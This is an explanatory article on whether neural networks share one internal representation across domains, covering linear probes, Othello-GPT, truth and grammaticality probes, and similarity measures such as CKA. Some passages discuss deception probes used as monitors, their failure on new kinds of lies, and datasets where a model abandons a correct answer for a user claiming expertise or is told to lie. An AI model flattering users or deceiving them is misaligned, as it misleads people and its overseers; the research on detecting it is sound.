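# Do neural networks have one internal model beneath their domain-specific ones? Tests for shared representations

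## What would it mean for one representation to lie beneath many?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm adjusts until the network performs well on example data. Researchers have found structures inside trained networks that nobody programmed in. These structures correspond to things such as the state of a game board, the locations of cities, or a reviewer's mood. A large language model, which is a network that learns to predict text, probably contains many of them. How they relate is an open question. They could all draw on one underlying representation of the world, or the network could store and use each one separately, with little to keep them in agreement.

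In a feature for MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), the magazine's January/February issue, Will Douglas Heaven described an experiment on how Anthropic's language model, Claude, answers questions about bananas. Claude says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. According to Heaven, Anthropic's researchers found that one part of the model supplies the fact that bananas are yellow, while another part supplies the verdict that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true, rather than Claude checking each claim against one store of information about bananas, as might be expected. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, compared this to a book that names pizza as the best food on page five and pasta on page 17, where it would be odd to ask which answer is the book's real one.

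The research behind the story, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), has a narrower finding about how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes-or-no questions about a banana's colour. The researchers found two groups of attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in a text to another. "Concordance heads" respond when the colour fits the fruit, and "discordance heads" respond when it does not. When the researchers weakened the encoding of "yellow" and strengthened that of "red" at the input to these heads, the model's answer changed from Yes to No. They saw no clear evidence of a step they had expected, in which the model works out the banana's colour before comparing it with the colour in the question.

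Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary. In the banana case, they traced only how Haiku checks claims, not how it answers an open question such as what colour a banana is, so the contrast between a part that supplies the fact and a part that supplies the verdict rests partly on other studies. The result also involves a good deal of sharing, since both groups of heads read the same kinds of banana and colour encodings, and the same heads help distinguish the correct sum 18+5=23 from the incorrect 18+6=23. Whether the model has one representation here or several depends on what counts as sharing.

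### Activations, features and sub-models

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called an activation, which one can picture as a point (a vector) in a space with one dimension per entry. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer reads that vector and adds its result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a communication channel that the network's components share. A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that many concepts correspond to directions in this space. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) expresses it as a sum in which an activation *x* is roughly *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is the direction for one concept and each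 *f* is the strength of that concept on the current input. Researchers call such a direction a feature. A representation here means the pattern of activity by which a network encodes something about its input or the world, and a feature is the simplest case.

A network seems to encode far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them cannot all be at right angles, and they interfere with one another. To recover these directions, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) used autoencoders for the small language model GPT-2 that list about 32,000 directions for a residual stream of 768 numbers, with 32 active at a time. The learned directions are candidate features, and *From Approximation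 to Emergence* counts a feature as scientifically useful only when a causal test supports its interpretation. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, doubts that autoencoders are necessary. He argues that the individual neurons of modern models are mostly readable without them. A preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, though he warns that the figure depends on the chosen threshold. If he is right, researchers would still need to test whether domains share a representation, but they could run those tests on neurons directly.

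A domain-specific sub-model is the part of a network's representation and computation that handles one domain or task, such as tracking a chess position or locating cities. It may be spread across many layers and overlap with other sub-models, and researchers try to measure how much they overlap.

### What counts as an internal model

People use "model" loosely in this area, and arguments about whether a network "has a world model" often turn out to be arguments about the word. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition that experimenters can test. Let *W* be the world and let *α* be the process that turns the world into the network's inputs. Cut the network at some layer, so that a first half *f*₁ computes the activations *Z* and a second half *f*₂ computes the output from them. The activations contain a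 world model *M* if two functions exist, a modelling function *φ* from the world to *M* and a read-out function *g* from the activations to *M*, such that

*φ*(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*))) for every state *w* of the world.

For a network that answers questions about cities, *M* could be the latitude and longitude of each city, *φ* the act of looking them up in an atlas, and *g* a linear formula that computes two numbers from an activation. The equation then requires the position computed from the activation to match the one in the atlas, though in practice researchers accept a good approximation.

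Both functions must be simple, because a complex enough *g* could extract almost anything from almost any activation, and the result would then come from *g* rather than the network. Li and colleagues add three conditions to rule out less obvious trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function reads it from the input. This is hard to satisfy because statistics on which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world, so finding geography inside a language model does not by itself show that the network worked anything out. The model is "emergent" if no simple function reads it from the output either. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. Their example is a neuron that Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network that had learned to continue Amazon reviews. Its value tracked the reviewer's sentiment, and when the researchers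 fixed it at zero or at one, the network produced negative or positive text.

The definition is looser than everyday usage in that the network need not simulate what would happen if someone acted on the world. It is also stricter, since a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table would not qualify, because accuracy alone does not show what is inside the program.

Li and colleagues also define a "local" world model, which holds only for some subset of the world's states. They cite a language model that tracked the state of a small fictional world while reading descriptions of actions in it, with no evidence that the same internal variables explained anything on other text. This comes close to a domain-specific sub-model, and they speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems. The definition does not settle whether they are right,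 because it applies to one model *M* at a time. Two local models could both satisfy it whether they are read from the same directions in the activations or from entirely different ones.

### Two different questions about sharing

Discussions of shared representations often merge two questions. The first is whether the part of a network that handles distances and the part that handles directions rely on the same internal map. The second is whether separately trained networks have similar maps. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of the world, concerns the second question.

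Answering one question doesn't answer the other. Two networks could closely resemble each other because both contain the same collection of disconnected sub-models, and a single network could use one representation for every task even if no other network has a similar one. The two questions are easy to confuse in practice because researchers use the same measuring tools for both.

### Four grades of sharing

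Within a single network, "shared" can still mean several things. A small example comes from *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, in which Park (2026) trained transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. A typical task is to give the distance between two cities, each represented by an identifier; other tasks involve compass directions, angles or the area of a triangle. The networks receive only identifiers and answers, never coordinates. If one such network answers questions about both distances and directions, in what sense might it use one map for both?

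The weakest sense is presence, which means that the network's activations contain the relevant variable in each task. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small regression that reads a chosen variable from activations, on distance questions and another on direction questions, and both recover each city's coordinates. Park could decode coordinates in this way from most of the tasks. But the two probes may rely on different directions in activation space, so the network could still have two separate maps. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in general terms that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

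A common code is a stricter requirement. The same direction in activation space must represent longitude whether the question concerns distance or compass direction, and a probe trained on one task must work on the other without retraining. Park's single-task networks represented the same cities in different ways. Training on distances arranged the cities in thread-like structures, while training on compass directions produced fragmented clusters. Because each task had its own network, these results do not show that one network would keep two codes.

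Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found different codes for the same information inside one language model. They placed fruit names on a hidden grid, showed the model a random walk between neighbouring fruits, and asked which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. Probes recovered the grid about equally well whether the prompt contained no worked demonstrations from other grids or as many as 32. But a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, even though the final question was identical. The study compared two kinds of prompt rather than two tasks, but it shows that one model can encode the same variable in different ways.

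Common use also requires each task's answer to depend on the common code. In the city network, a researcher could edit the activations to move Lima's longitude ten degrees east. If both tasks compute from that code, Lima's distance and bearing from Lagos should both change to match the new position. If only the distance changes, the direction task gets its answers elsewhere, perhaps from memorised pairs, and doesn't use the coordinates present in its activations. Matsutani and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their grids. Compared with erasing random directions, erasing the grid representation damaged the answers more when the prompt contained demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the model built the representation just as well but relied on it less.

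The last grade is spread, meaning that a change the network learns through one task reaches the others. If the city network stores each city's position once and uses it for every task, it should give correct bearings for a new city after learning only distances to it. Park tested this with 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and a network that had already mastered seven tasks. The extra training included a small sample of the other tasks to aid transfer. Even so, when the network learned the new cities through distance questions, it could use them only for distances. Learning them through angle questions helped it on all the tasks.

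Common use does not guarantee spread, because both tasks may use the same coordinates for the old cities while further training writes a new city into a part of the computation that serves only distances. Spread does not prove a common code either, since training might update two separate maps in parallel. The other three conditions do build on each other, because a code has to be present before it can be common and common before both tasks can use it. Even if a network met all four conditions for distances and directions, that would be evidence about only two tasks. It would fall well short of establishing a model of models, a single representation from which the variables of all the sub-models follow and which keeps them consistent.

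### Why the grade matters

Someone who oversees an AI system may hope to use one internal representation to predict what the system will do in other situations. If the representation had a common code across tasks, a monitor that works on one task would also work on the next. If the system also used it in both tasks, the monitor's readings would be somewhat informative about behaviour in the second. The representation's presence in both tasks guarantees neither, and the probes that failed when Matsutani and colleagues removed the demonstrations are a small example of the risk. In MIT Technology Review, Heaven makes a related point about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Predicting a model's behaviour from assumptions about its inner state works only if the model has something like the mental coherence of most people. Batson told Heaven that a user might be talking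 to Claude, and then Claude "wanders off" and the user is talking to something else.

Separate mechanisms also allow a model to contradict itself without detecting the conflict. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, reported that ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 and then judged "7+8=15" to be false. The 2023 version of GPT-4 gave answers that were consistent with its own judgments 76% of the time. Fine-tuning the open model Alpaca-30B on its own consistent answers raised its consistency from 60% to 93%. *The Validation Gap* (2025) looked for the mechanism in four small open models that compute arithmetic but fail to validate it. It identified "consistency heads", which compare the digits of a worked result with those of the final answer. These heads can miss a wrong number that appears in both places,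 and patching a small subset of them significantly improved the models' detection of exactly those errors.

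## What does a probe show, and when does it show sharing?

Most of the evidence that a network contains an internal model of some domain starts with a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations contain the latitude of places. She runs thousands of place names through the model and saves the activation *h* that one layer produces at the last token of each name. An atlas supplies the label *y*, the true latitude. She sets some of the places aside, and on the rest she searches for the numbers *W* and *b* that bring

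*ŷ* = *Wh* + *b*

as close to *y* as possible. *W* has one weight for each entry of the activation, so it picks out a direction in activation space, while *b* is an offset that moves every reading up or down by the same amount. She then applies the formula to the places she set aside. A common score is *R*², the proportion of the variation in latitude that the readings account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a sentence is true, she fits the same kind of formula and counts any reading above a threshold as a yes.

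The language model stays fixed while the probe is trained, and only *W* and *b* change. If the probe works on new places, latitude is linearly readable at that layer, meaning that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover it. This shows that the layer contains information about latitude, but not that the network uses it. The probe may even have combined several simpler signals into a quantity that the network never computes.

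### Ruling out memorisation and the text itself

A probe with enough parameters can learn a task by itself, whatever the network encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this with a control task. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real score and the control score the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A larger, nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on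 the real task, but the nonlinear one could have reached most of its score by memorising words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best solution is therefore to memorise each word's label, so the task no longer resembles language. Researchers can also design a control for a specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when the researchers patch them in. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among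 states at the same position, and all 50 of the study's main probes outperformed it.

An untrained network with the same architecture but random parameters gives another baseline. Its layers still preserve much of the input, so probes on them often beat chance, and only the improvement over that level results from training.

A stricter baseline predicts the label from the input alone, without the network. Activations are computed from the input, so they cannot contain more information about a variable than the input does, and even a crude summary of the text may predict the label well. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calls the score from such a summary the floor and asks how much of the distance between the floor and the best possible score the probe covers. Garg's rechecks of several well-known probes changed how much some of them show.

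### Othello-GPT and the board

The best-known early case is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022), which trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps. The network received only lists of moves such as "A4", never the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, Li and colleagues also trained another copy after choosing one of the four possible opening moves and removing every game that began with it. This copy's error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

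They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. That difference makes it unlikely that the nonlinear probe was computing the board state by itself.

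Li and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. These results are evidence that the network uses the board information, which a probe alone cannot show.

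A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the need for a nonlinear probe depended on the choice of labels. The paper labelled each square "mine" if its disc belonged to the player about to move, "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, and "empty" otherwise. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% for a linear probe on colours. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction can represent black throughout the game. Editing also became simpler, because adding the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer flipped a disc, leaving 0.10 errors per position. Garg's recheck supports the new labels. A summary that records who placed each disc but ignores flips predicts 80% of the squares' colours, more than the linear colour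 probe in his comparison, whereas the "mine or yours" probe covers 92% of the distance between its floor and a perfect score.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since found the board layout in seven other language models that they trained on the game. These results don't show whether representations are shared across domains, since Othello-GPT has only one domain. Even within Othello, the network may have ways to find legal moves without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, and later researchers have described the same network as a collection of local rules.

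### Maps and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied linear probes to ordinary language models, Meta's open Llama-2 family. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the models and trained probes to read latitude and longitude. Separate datasets covered the United States, New York City, the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an *R*² of 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures, but only 0.36 for New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

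Place names alone give some information about location. Garg predicted coordinates from short runs of letters in each name, without any language model, and reached an *R*² of 0.61 for the world. The published probes explain much of the variance that the letters leave unexplained, so the result for the world holds up. For New York, the letters alone reached 0.33, about the same as the largest model's probe, so this test gives little support to the claim that Llama-2 has a map of the city.

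Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the probe could be building the map itself. A model might encode only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for every country, and the probe could then attach the right latitude to each direction. They withheld whole countries from the probe's training data and measured, for each place, the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. In the 70-billion-parameter model, withholding countries raised the score from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right position relative to the others but the wrong absolute position. The researchers took this as weak evidence of a real map, since the model could instead encode a hierarchy of regions that do not follow borders.

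Gurnee and Tegmark also withheld whole types of place, such as natural landmarks. For the world data, the same error rose only from 0.11 to 0.15, which suggests that different types of place largely share a code for location. But this tests only a narrow kind of variation. They trained the space and time probes separately, and good readings from both fit two unconnected sub-models as well as they fit one. They also did not compare how the model represents a city when it has to estimate a distance with how it represents the city when it has to name the local currency.

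### Applying one probe to a second task

A researcher tests for a common code by fitting *W* and *b* on task A and applying them unchanged to task B, as Matsutani and colleagues did with their two kinds of prompt.

Neuroscientists use the same test on brain recordings. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, call the score cross-condition generalization performance. An ordinary test trains a decoder on samples from every condition and checks it on new samples from the same conditions. The cross-condition version withholds some conditions from training and checks the decoder on those. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* illustrates this test with points on a ring. A researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the top from the bottom using only the left half, then tests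 it on the right half. If the ring lies flat in a plane, the classifier works on both halves. If the ring bends through many dimensions, the boundary that works on the left may fail on the right, even though a linear classifier can separate top from bottom well within each half.

Benna's group reported in the proceedings of the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) that activity in three brain areas of monkeys had a geometry that allows this kind of generalization for several variables at once. They also reported that a simulated network developed a similar geometry during training. A common code can also appear gradually. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, two sets of stimuli used different pairs of colours to signal the same two contexts. At the start of learning, neurons that distinguished the contexts in one set tended not to do so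 in the other. By the end, a decoder trained on either set worked on the other.

A transfer score means little without a within-task score for comparison, which comes from a probe trained and tested on B. Suppose a probe trained on A gets 75% of yes-or-no labels right on B, where chance is 50%. If a probe trained on B gets 78%, nearly everything readable in B is readable through A's direction. If it gets 99%, the transferred probe recovers about half of that probe's improvement over chance. If B's own probe is at chance, failed transfer shows only that the variable isn't linearly readable in B.

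The within-task score is an imperfect upper bound on transfer performance. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and found that those trained on simple factual statements generally did better than those trained on MMLU itself. Evidently, training on cleaner examples from another dataset can locate a direction more accurately than training on noisy examples from the task being tested.

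### Truth across topics and kinds of lie

Researchers have applied this test to truth more than to almost any other variable, partly because a probe that detected falsehoods on every subject could serve as a lie detector. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple true and false statements, along with negated versions, on unrelated topics such as which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, and what a Spanish word means. One of their probes, now widely used, takes the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones.

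In the two larger LLaMA-2 models tested, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words as true or false. Representations were less shared across types of statement in smaller models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions were the same.

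Garg's baseline shows why transfer can be better evidence than a high score on one dataset. In the number comparisons, the wording alone predicts truth with 97–99% accuracy, so a good probe score there shows very little. But a text classifier trained on those comparisons is at chance on the Spanish statements, where the transferred probes reach 97%, so the common signal can't come from shared wording.

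*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why such a direction might exist. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a network that can distinguish the two kinds of text will predict the next words better. In the paper's one-layer model, this pattern in the data was enough to produce a linear truth direction, which appeared only after the model had memorised individual facts.

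Wider tests have been less encouraging. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes failed to transfer between markedly different tasks, and that probes trained on different tasks pointed in dissimilar directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sets of results. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes scored above 0.95 within each type and transferred well among all five.

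Probes trained on the five truth types failed on two kinds of lie, scoring about 0.55. In one dataset, the model answers a science question, then switches to a different answer endorsed by a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. A single probe trained on all the domains together performed well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions that work in all domains coexist with directions that work in only some and directions that work in just one.

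The joint probe is weaker evidence of a common code than the transfer results. Ying and colleagues note that it had labels from every domain, so it could have added together several domain-specific directions. Gurnee and Tegmark had a similar concern that a latitude probe might add together countries. But Ying and colleagues' results also weaken the case for complete separation. In their data, activations vary along fewer than 100 or so effective dimensions out of 8,192, and two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions while giving nearly the same readings. Similarity weighted by how much the activations vary predicted transfer with an *R*² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the usual measure.

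The most recent results on lies are closer to the pessimistic view. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes with the most data and full access to the model averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. More training data sometimes made transfer worse, perhaps because it fitted the probe more closely to one type of lie. Smaller changes can also make probes fail. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), truth probes for medical questions mostly still worked after a change in language style but failed to transfer between two collections of exam questions.

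### Grammaticality across six languages

Transfer looks more promising for grammaticality. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether 25 models, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, encode the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a way that carries over between rules of grammar and between languages. They used the difference-of-averages probe from Marks and Tegmark, usually fitted to 1,600 sentences. As a control, they fitted probes to the same kind of sentences with shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful if it beat the shuffled version significantly and by at least five percentage points.

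Li and Kim trained one set of probes on mixed examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on 67 English datasets, each about a particular construction. The share of datasets on which the probes succeeded ranged from 13% for the smallest model to 94% for Qwen3-14B. Li and Kim also trained probes on each of 40 datasets and tested them on all 40. When the probes read the activation at the end of the sentence, excluding tests on the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points. Accuracy was still 6.6% higher on average within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so the representation is not completely uniform.

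The researchers controlled for cues that resemble grammaticality. Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, so the researchers trained some probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. No model's average accuracy fell by more than about three percentage points. They also tested the probes on other properties that make sentences seem odd, including implausibility and falsehood. Only 11% of transfers to these properties succeeded, compared with 56% between grammatical datasets.

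To compare languages, Li and Kim applied probes trained on English to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese in five of the strongest models. In the two Llama models, these probes succeeded almost as often as probes trained on other datasets in the same language. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they succeeded much less often, although some transfers worked in every model. The representation of grammaticality therefore seems to be partly shared across several languages in some models, but much less shared in others of similar size.

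Even the successful probes were only modestly accurate, averaging 66.6% in English and 61.4% in the other languages, compared with 50% for chance. Li and Kim chose a deliberately simple probe and did not search for the best layer, which probably explains some of the low accuracy. The results show that a direction carries some information about grammaticality across languages, but they don't establish how much of each model's grammatical knowledge that direction accounts for.

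### Why a common code can fail the test

A probe can fail to transfer between two tasks even if they share a code. If a different prompt format moves all of task B's activations by the same amount, the probe's readings also shift by a constant, and a probe with the right direction will have the wrong threshold. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected something similar when their date probes did badly on a withheld type of artwork. The predicted dates were off, but their order was still largely right. Researchers can reduce the problem by subtracting each dataset's average activation, as Marks and Tegmark did, or by scoring only the order of the readings. AUROC depends only on that order, so a constant shift cannot explain the AUROC of 0.67 for new types of lie.

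The network may also encode the variable in a way that a single linear probe cannot decode across both conditions. In Othello-GPT, for example, a probe trained to distinguish black from white using only one player's turns would get the colours backwards on the other player's turns. A researcher might conclude that the network has two opposing representations of the board, when it has one that encodes each piece's colour relative to the player whose turn it is.

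The training set may also have taught the probe the wrong thing. In true positive statements about cities, the city and the country are closely associated, as Beijing and China are, but in true statements with "not" they usually aren't. A probe trained only on the positive statements can learn to detect association instead of truth and fail on the negations, even if the network has a good truth direction. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that adding examples in just four styles of writing helped deception probes generalise to unseen styles.

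*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) gives direct evidence that an ordinary probe can miss a usable common signal. When the study restricted probes to a few of the main directions of variation in the training data, they transferred almost as well as probes trained on the target task. Choosing those directions is difficult, because how well they separated honest from deceptive examples in either dataset alone did not reliably indicate which ones to use.

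### Why separate codes can pass it

A probe can also transfer because both tasks contain the same superficial cue. Marks and Tegmark checked an obvious one, that true sentences tend to be more probable. They trained probes to predict whether the last token of a text was likely or unlikely, using text that was neither true nor false. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, where probability and truth go together, but worse than chance on datasets where the two diverge, such as some of the negations. If the researchers had tested only the Spanish statements, they might have mistaken a probability probe for a truth probe.

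The instructions in a prompt can also be a cue. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that one family of probes detected whether the model had been instructed to deceive, whether or not the deception succeeded. Such a probe would transfer between any tasks with similar instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier truth and deception probes on models playing characters who hold false beliefs. It attributes differences between the probes to how well their training data separates the intended concept from others.

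Even datasets from different sources can share wording. Garg examined conversations in which a language model plays a user of a certain age, gender, education or income. A text-only classifier trained on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 identified these attributes with 76–90% accuracy in conversations generated by Llama-2-Chat. A probe on a model's activations could therefore transfer just as well without showing that the model represents its users.

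Even a genuine common code may have little effect on what the model does. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it answered factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, while the general direction slightly reduced it. Marks and Tegmark had found much larger effects in LLaMA-2-13B. A direction learned from statements about cities and their negations moved the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish words most of the way from false to true, and almost all the way from true to false. But a direction learned from text that was merely probable or improbable also moved them more than halfway.

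## How is the geometry of two representations compared?

A probe reads one variable, which the researcher must choose in advance. Researchers can also look for shared representations without choosing a variable, by comparing whole sets of activations. They run the same items through two networks, or through one network in two settings, and measure how similar the two arrangements of items are. For example, if both networks contain a map of the world, Lima should lie closer to Quito than to Oslo in the activations of each.

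### Why the numbers cannot be compared directly

Suppose two language models read the word "Lima", and one produces an activation of 768 numbers while the other produces 4,096. The two lists can't be matched entry by entry. Even if they were the same length, the twelfth number in one need not correspond to the twelfth in the other, because training starts from random parameters and a piece of information can end up in any entry or spread over many. The overall scale is also arbitrary, since a network can produce activations ten times as large if the weights in its next layer are one tenth as large.

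Every comparison method ignores some differences between representations. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) describes choosing which ones to ignore as the main difficulty. It treats the order and sign of the dimensions as arbitrary and each item's nearest neighbours as fundamental, but does not claim that this is the only correct choice.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that a measure should give the same score after either set of activations is rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled. These changes preserve the relative distances between items. Other invertible linear transformations can stretch some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores these too gives every representation the same score when a network has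 at least as many dimensions as there are items. With that many independent dimensions, some linear transformation turns any arrangement of the items into any other. One reason to ignore stretching is that the next layer could undo it with different weights. But they argued that the amount of stretching carries information, because networks trained from different random starting points develop similar principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most.

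Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical method, follows the permissive rule. It finds a weighted sum of the entries in each representation so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more pairs of sums and averages the correlations.

### Comparing tables of distances

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) to neuroscience in 2008. It avoids matching neurons with neurons by comparing the relations between items:

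1. Choose *n* items and record the activation that each one produces in the first system.
2. Compute the distance between the activations for every pair of items, which gives a table with *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different entries.
3. Make the same table for the second system, with the items in the same order.
4. Correlate the two lists of distances.

The two systems need only the items in common. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* made such distance tables for 24 objects from two kinds of brain recording and from the layers of an image-recognition network. It compared them by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that the table shows which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. One of the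 tables can also come from a hypothesis. To test whether a network represents a map, a researcher can correlate the distances between cities in its activations with their distances in an atlas.

### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues recommended centered kernel alignment (CKA), which has become one of the most popular measures for neural networks. Let *X* be a table with one row per item and one column per activation entry, and let *Y* be the corresponding table for the other representation. Subtract each column's average, so that every column is centred on zero. The linear version of CKA is then

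CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*′*X*‖² / (‖*X*′*X*‖ ‖*Y*′*Y*‖).

The prime marks a transposed table, with rows and columns exchanged, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Apart from a constant factor, *Y*′*X* contains the covariance of every entry in one representation with every entry in the other. The numerator sums the squares of these covariances, and the denominator scales the result so that a representation scores 1 when compared with itself. A score of 0 means that no entry in one representation covaries with any entry in the other.

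Linear CKA, like RSA, compares two item-by-item tables, but it uses dot products instead of distances. The table *XX*′ gives the dot product of every pair of items' activations, which is another measure of how alike they are. Multiplying the matching entries of *XX*′ and *YY*′ and adding up the results gives ‖*Y*′*X*‖², so linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Other versions of CKA use a similarity that falls off with distance, which lets the researcher give more weight to items that are close together.

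CKA is also related to CCA. According to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), the main difference is that CKA weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. If the activations spread ten times as far along one direction as along another, the first has 100 times the variance and contributes 10,000 times as much to ‖*Y*′*Y*‖².

### Rotation, neighbours and stitching

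The Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation. The researcher centres both representations, scales each to a total size of 1, and finds the rotation or reflection *R* that brings *X* closest to *Y*. If one representation is narrower, columns of zeros make up the difference. The squared distance that remains is

‖*Y* − *XR*‖² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2‖*X*′*Y*‖\*,

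where ‖ ‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It ranges from 0 for two arrangements of the same shape to 2 for two with nothing in common.

Mutual nearest neighbours use much less of the geometry. For each item, the researcher lists the *k* closest items in each representation and calculates the share that appears in both lists, then averages these shares over all items. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, call such measures ordinal because they depend on the order of the distances and not their size, and call CKA cardinal because it depends on the sizes. Two representations could agree on Lima's nearest cities even if one places Europe twice as far from South America as the other does.

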